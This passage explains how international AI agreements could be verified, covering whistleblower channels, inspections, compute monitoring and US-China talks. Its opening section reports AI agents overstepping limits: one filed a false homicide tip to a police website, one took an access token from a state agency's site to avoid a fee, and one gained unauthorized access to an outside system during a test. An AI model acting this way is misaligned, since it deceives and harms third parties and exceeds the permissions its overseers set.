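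In a second case that month, the victim did not notice anything wrong. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, a website run by the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved murder. The sender claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the tip during an automated test on randomly chosen websites. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit filling in forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

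The tip went to spam and never reached the unit that vets information for investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some on US government websites. In another, described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, a model obtained an access token from a state agency's site and used it to avoid a fee for data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, so they are a weak test of what victims can detect, since nobody has much reason to trace a harm that small.

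A more serious case also took months to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, missed the incident. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as severe.

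In all three cases, the victim learned the source only because the developer disclosed what it had found. This fits Dai's theory reasonably well, because victims who cannot see the source are poor monitors. Engadget reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's admission. On October 9, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Such a rule, like the US-China channel for AI incidents, depends on developers reporting honestly, and a company that had deliberately trained a forbidden model would have a strong reason to delete the records.

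If inspectors waited for a forbidden model to cause trouble, the violator would also have finished training it by then. To catch the training itself, inspectors need information from people closer to it than the victims are.

### People who could notice instead

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in the paper that introduced GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. How many people on a project would know about a violation depends on what the violator is trying to hide.

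| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False account of a declared training run | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials who ordered it; specialists who deceive the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work in a known data center | The same groups, plus staff who manage the cluster |
| Hidden data center | The same groups, plus builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; finance and legal staff |

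Suppliers may hold useful evidence without knowing what a customer is doing. For example, a violator could hide a data center from satellites by building it under water, but very few companies have experience doing this. Changing a chip's design to defeat its security features would also be hard to keep secret. An expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about such a change, because it needs several levels of approval.

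Rival developers, like exporters, have a motive to report violations, since they could lose customers to a forbidden model. They may hear that a competitor is hiring unusual specialists or renting chips through other firms. But a false accusation could also help a rival's business, so inspectors would need other evidence. If both companies are in the violating country, their government may ignore the complaint.

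Intelligence agencies can search for violations without the suspect's cooperation by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and following payments for chips. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to these agencies, because giving an international organization that power would expose every member to new risks. Under an agreement between the United States, China and others, a small country could count on the two rivals to watch each other. This would work less well if both had reasons to keep quiet, such as violations of their own.

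Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs. Chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips. Agencies could look for it by running sting operations, such as offering researchers jobs on a fake secret project, or by reading what researchers publish. Some people who reject the agreement on principle might announce their results.

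### How a whistleblower could reach inspectors

A hotline or an encrypted website would not protect an engineer whose computer is under surveillance or who works in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a channel based on regular in-person meetings.

- Visits: The agreement would require companies to send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps near the company's offices. Everyone would stay equally long, so that a whistleblower did not stand out.
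- Checking declarations: Employees would read what the company had declared about their own work, such as the code they wrote or the number of chips their project used. An engineer who knows of no violation may still recognize that a figure is wrong.
- Protecting company secrets: The declarations could be on a computer that a company representative watches to prevent copying. Neither that representative nor the inspector would see the screen. Both sides would agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask.
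- Rewards: The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

A company might leave some employees off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether the people it sends know what their jobs require. Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each.

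Rewards can attract false reports. If there were 100,000 employees and one in every thousand made a mistaken or invented report each year, inspectors would have 100 false reports to investigate. Paying only for reports that inspectors can confirm would discourage invented reports, but not honest mistakes.

### Interviews and people inside the company

An employee may accidentally reveal a violation in an interview. Inspectors can question employees separately and compare their accounts of what a cluster was doing in a given week. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

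Scher suggests that the researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. But if that country is the suspected violator, having its official in the room could frighten the researcher into silence. The whistleblower channel avoids this problem by keeping the employee's answers from the company.

Proposals also differ on lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would fund research into better tests and treat even weak results as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

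Inspectors could also work permanently at the largest developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to require five or more employees from different divisions to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher expects these statements to achieve little against a highly competent violator. Both methods cover only companies that inspectors already know about.

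### Why hundreds of insiders may stay silent

Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

After two years it would be about 87%. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because colleagues on a secret project do not decide independently. The same security officers vet them, they face the same punishment, and they may share a belief that the project protects their country.

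Suppose that in nine secret projects out of ten, the staff are so loyal that nobody would ever talk, while in the tenth, each person has a 5% chance of reporting. The average insider still has a 0.5% chance of reporting, but inspectors would hear about only one project in ten. Violators also choose their own staff, so a competent one will try to pick people who would never talk.

South Africa's nuclear program shows how long such loyalty can last. The country built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993. By Dai's account, the program had been kept from the public for about 20 years. If 200 people had known, each with an independent 0.5% chance per year of speaking publicly, the chance of 20 years of silence would have been about one in 500 million.

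Other governments knew more about the program. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence confirmed them. A test site in a desert is much easier to see from space than a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

Despite the size of the Soviet biological weapons program, Western governments learned many of its details from one defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, about 16 years after it began to expand. If 10,000 people worked in it in a typical year, that is one major disclosure per 160,000 person-years. At that rate, a violation known to 200 insiders would have about a 0.1% chance per year of being disclosed by one of them. The comparison is rough, since many employees knew only part of the truth and Soviet citizens could not easily contact foreigners. Protecting and rewarding insiders who report violations might make disclosure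 much more likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How far to rely on insiders

The best argument for using insiders is that inspectors could start immediately, without waiting for new chips or sensors. A builder or accountant can report a data center that is missing from every list. Insiders also make technical checks harder to defeat, because a violator needs people to tamper with chips or falsify records. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. This judgment is not based on a test, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of both methods as unclear.

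Retaliation against insiders is a serious obstacle to reporting when the state itself is breaking the agreement. If only 20 people know about a project, the security services have a short list of suspects after any leak, and an offer of asylum helps only those who can get out. These insiders resemble the human rights victims in Dai's theory, who know what happened but have the most to fear from their own government. But foreign governments would have a much stronger interest in protecting an insider than a human rights victim, because the insider would have exposed a threat to their security.

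Automation could also reduce the number of insiders. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. If insiders act independently, cutting their number from 200 to 20 lowers the chance that at least one reports a violation within a year from 63% to less than 10%. Some people would still have to run the organization and maintain its data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train the AI systems that do their engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be able to report the violation.

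## Proposed AI agreements and the inspections they choose

When an engineer reports a forbidden training run, an organization with the authority to investigate is needed. No such organization exists for AI, but researchers have proposed several. The proposals differ in what members declare and who inspects them, partly because they are designed to achieve different things.

### Three designs

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), perhaps for decades. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and no run could exceed 10^24 FLOP. These rules would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24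 FLOP to train.

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would first locate the world's AI chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would then have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to verify compliance. Both members would probably need their own checks, because neither could outvote the other if they disagreed about a violation.

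Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their proposal on past treaties rather than a particular limit on AI. It came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026. A new organization, modeled on the OPCW, would run a Global AI Monitoring Network that continuously collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data look unusual or a member requests a visit. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically.

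*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement that restrains developers much less. The United States and China could train models of any size but would have to declare runs above an agreed threshold in advance and accept monitoring of them. National laws would oblige developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrowly defined extracts from these records with chip inventories. Each government would get early warning of the other's progress without having to slow its own.

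| | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Left open | No undeclared run above an agreed threshold |
| What members report | Chips, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Data on power, chip exports and cloud use | Large training runs, in advance |
| Routine checks | Inspectors with continuing access to chips | Remote monitoring; visits to the largest sites | Comparison of records with chip inventories |
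| What starts a special investigation | Search for undeclared chips | An anomaly or a member's request | Evidence of noncompliance |
| Who inspects | Technical body under a US-Chinese council, plus both states' own agencies | New international organization | Joint US-Chinese secretariat |

Chinese and Western researchers also worked together on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which they ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Most of the checks in the table combine more than one of these. For example, a site visit is a form of oversight, but the inspector may be there to collect a tamper-evident record, which is closer to proof. The researchers aim to support dialogue between the two countries, and they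 conclude that finding arrangements both could accept will take further research and testing with officials and companies.

### Triggers in place of accusations

Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty require one country to accuse another, and none has ever taken place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by having inspections triggered automatically.

The number of unnecessary inspections depends on how sensitive the trigger is. If the network watched 1,000 data centers and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year. For comparison, the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025. Visits that frequent would carry little stigma but would require a large staff. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce unnecessary visits to 12 a year, but the network would probably miss more real violations.

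The trigger also needs data that a suspect cannot withhold. National utilities would supply the electricity figures, and operators could stop volunteering measurements, so the treaty would have to treat missing data as an anomaly too. A government can also refuse an automatically triggered visit, just as North Korea refused the one that Hans Blix requested in 1993.

Recruiting inspectors may be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s. Governments could afford that, although they would have to abandon the usual pay scales of international organizations. They might also drop the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which already causes it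 to lose experienced staff.

### Baker's lessons from nuclear arms control

In 2023, Baker concluded that verifying limits on AI development could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements had been, if governments prepared for it.

- Technology: Inspectors who gain access to AI hardware need a way to check it that protects secrets, resists tampering and has an acceptable price.
- Institutions: Governments should build an initial verification system even if it is incomplete. It should have the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to.

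The IAEA shows why an incomplete inspection system is still worth having. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA's board needed only about a year to confirm that the agency's existing power to conduct special inspections covered undeclared sites. A new organization would have had to negotiate that power first.

Later research largely supports Baker's view of the technology. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* describes one workable scheme. It needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, plus a data center, checked by both sides, that can run calculations on secret data without exposing it. Neither exists yet. Researchers showed in 2026 that power readings can reveal hidden training, but they tested this on only a few chips at a time.

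Governments have made less progress on institutions. The United States made a modest start by requiring developers to report their largest training runs, but it has since revoked that rule. No international body has even limited powers to inspect AI chips.

One of Baker's assumptions also looks weaker now. The 2023 study focused on AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, but developers can now add capabilities by letting a finished model compute for longer. Daley therefore regards monitoring training compute as defensible in the near term but not permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures have largely held since 1997, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its methods far more often than the OPCW does, which makes Baker's advice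 about institutions more important.

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with better algorithms by restricting research as well as training. The research restrictions would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

### Visits now or technology first

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. The draft treaty also begins with on-site inspections, while its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that would later reduce the number of visits. Its authors believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today.

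Under other proposals, inspections would begin only after the verification hardware is ready, because until then a government has few ways to protect its secrets from a rival's inspectors.

The two camps mostly agree on what the technology can do, but they disagree about how much sensitive information governments should risk exposing while they wait for better verification tools. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak such information, but they consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence much worse. A government that doubts this danger will give more weight to the risk of leaks. Better tools would make the agreement acceptable to more governments, but they would not persuade one that sees no need for limits.

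Inspectors who visit a company could also confirm that it stayed below 10^24 FLOP without learning whether its model was safe, which is what many people want to know. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict AI development until an international body approves a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because the science of AI safety is too immature for safety cases.

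Testing verification technology jointly could help before any agreement exists. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked out the test ban's monitoring system, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the treaty later adopted. Daley takes this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but warns that there isn't time to spend two decades on AI. He proposes short rounds of tests, possibly unofficial at first, in which agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust.

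### Separating compliance from secrets

The information that proves an AI data center's compliance is mixed with information a rival would want. The same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are training could also learn how a leading developer works and how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power.

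Daley describes how this can become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better software may not break the circle, because a program that finds hidden training runs in the data can find other secrets there as well. The inspected state must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from data stored today.

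He therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that the answer to the compliance question should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This develops what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over collected information.

Reporting schedules show why filtering is difficult. If a data center reports its total computation every day, a rival can see when a training run starts, when it stalls and how long repairs take. Reporting only once a quarter whether any run has passed the threshold reveals far less, but a 90-day run could be over before anyone hears of it. Daley insists on early detection because finding a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives no warning. If both sides trust the equipment, a better compromise would be for it to send an alert as soon as a run passes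 the threshold.

Cryptography is one way to address the problem of secrecy. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. A Chinese company could in principle show American inspectors that its records contain no training run above the threshold without letting them see the records.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a less elegant method that relies on more mature technology. Network taps would capture evidence of what the chips do, and the system would commit the chips' owner to those records so the owner could not change them later. Inspectors would examine a random sample in a facility with no outside connections, and gating equipment would limit what information left. The design keeps the cryptographic proofs in reserve in case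 they mature.

The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* comes close to part of what Daley wants, because the owner receives a copy of everything the inspectors get. But nobody has built it. Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filtering would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. No filter can control what intelligence agencies infer by combining an approved report with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A realistic aim is for inspections to add little to what a rival can already find out.

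Daley's other requirement is that the parties agree in advance on which threats to test, disclose who pays for the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty. During the test-ban debates, opponents relied on the assumptions most favorable to a cheater trying to muffle an underground explosion, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is hopeless. Agreeing on the tests in advance would not end arguments about how much risk is tolerable, but it would make it harder to invent new technical objections whenever an agreement came close.

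### What the leading state gains

Even an inspection that leaked nothing would not help if the leading country preferred to keep racing. Daley thinks mutual warning is attractive when both sides expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, the leader has little reason to reveal how far ahead it is. In simplified form, the leader gains from an agreement only if

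C > qV

V is the value of a lasting monopoly on the most advanced AI, and q is how much the agreement reduces the leader's chance of getting one. C is the benefit of the agreement, such as fewer surprises and less need for emergency build-ups. If V is 100 times C, reducing that chance by one percentage point cancels the whole benefit.

Sceptics in Washington make the same argument about China. An essay from NIPP, an American defense think tank, argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up. It also argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete with their whole industrial base. This second objection applies less to Daley's proposal, which sets no caps.

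*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead. However, it estimates that this lead is short, since the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. Its more fundamental argument is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Anyone who believes this would give V a negative value, because the winner of the race would also be a victim, and would consider almost any verifiable agreement worth having. The dispute over what the leader gains is therefore largely about how dangerous advanced AI is, which no inspection method can settle.

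### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have accepted nothing close to these proposals. In September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

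The channel relies entirely on self-reporting. Bessent says either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither side has to declare its chips or training runs or let anyone inspect them.

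The arrangement may work for accidents, even though it would not expose a deliberate violation. If an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese network, the US government has a good reason to tell China before China mistakes the breach for an attack.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the second round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Taiwan's United Daily News gave November 27 as the date of the round. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

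Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the week before. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule is particularly hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, and gives a more optimistic assessment of data centers.

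Neither government has recently suggested that it wants to slow AI development. Bessent said there was "no turning back" and that American companies must keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also said both leaders wanted regulations. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

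The United States can also limit Chinese compute without an agreement. On November 16 it tightened its export controls again, including on chips that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. These controls require neither Chinese consent nor Chinese inspections of American data centers. As long as American officials think the controls work, they have less reason to accept limits on American compute.

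Britain is seeking a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt an AI pact at its November 2027 summit in Manchester, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of a Politico report. Few people know what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

### Calls from the AI industry

Some of the pressure for verification comes from the companies that inspectors would visit. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose American legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies.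 He opposes a general pause, however.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might check, such as whether a data center runs only a model that has passed certain tests, or whether training follows agreed code and data. Some tools work for several claims and others for only one, so the people who build these tools want companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

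Evaluators who answer to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government, but their work would show how much access outsiders need and which secrets outsiders come across in the process. American companies would also have rules for admitting inspectors before a foreign government asked to send any.
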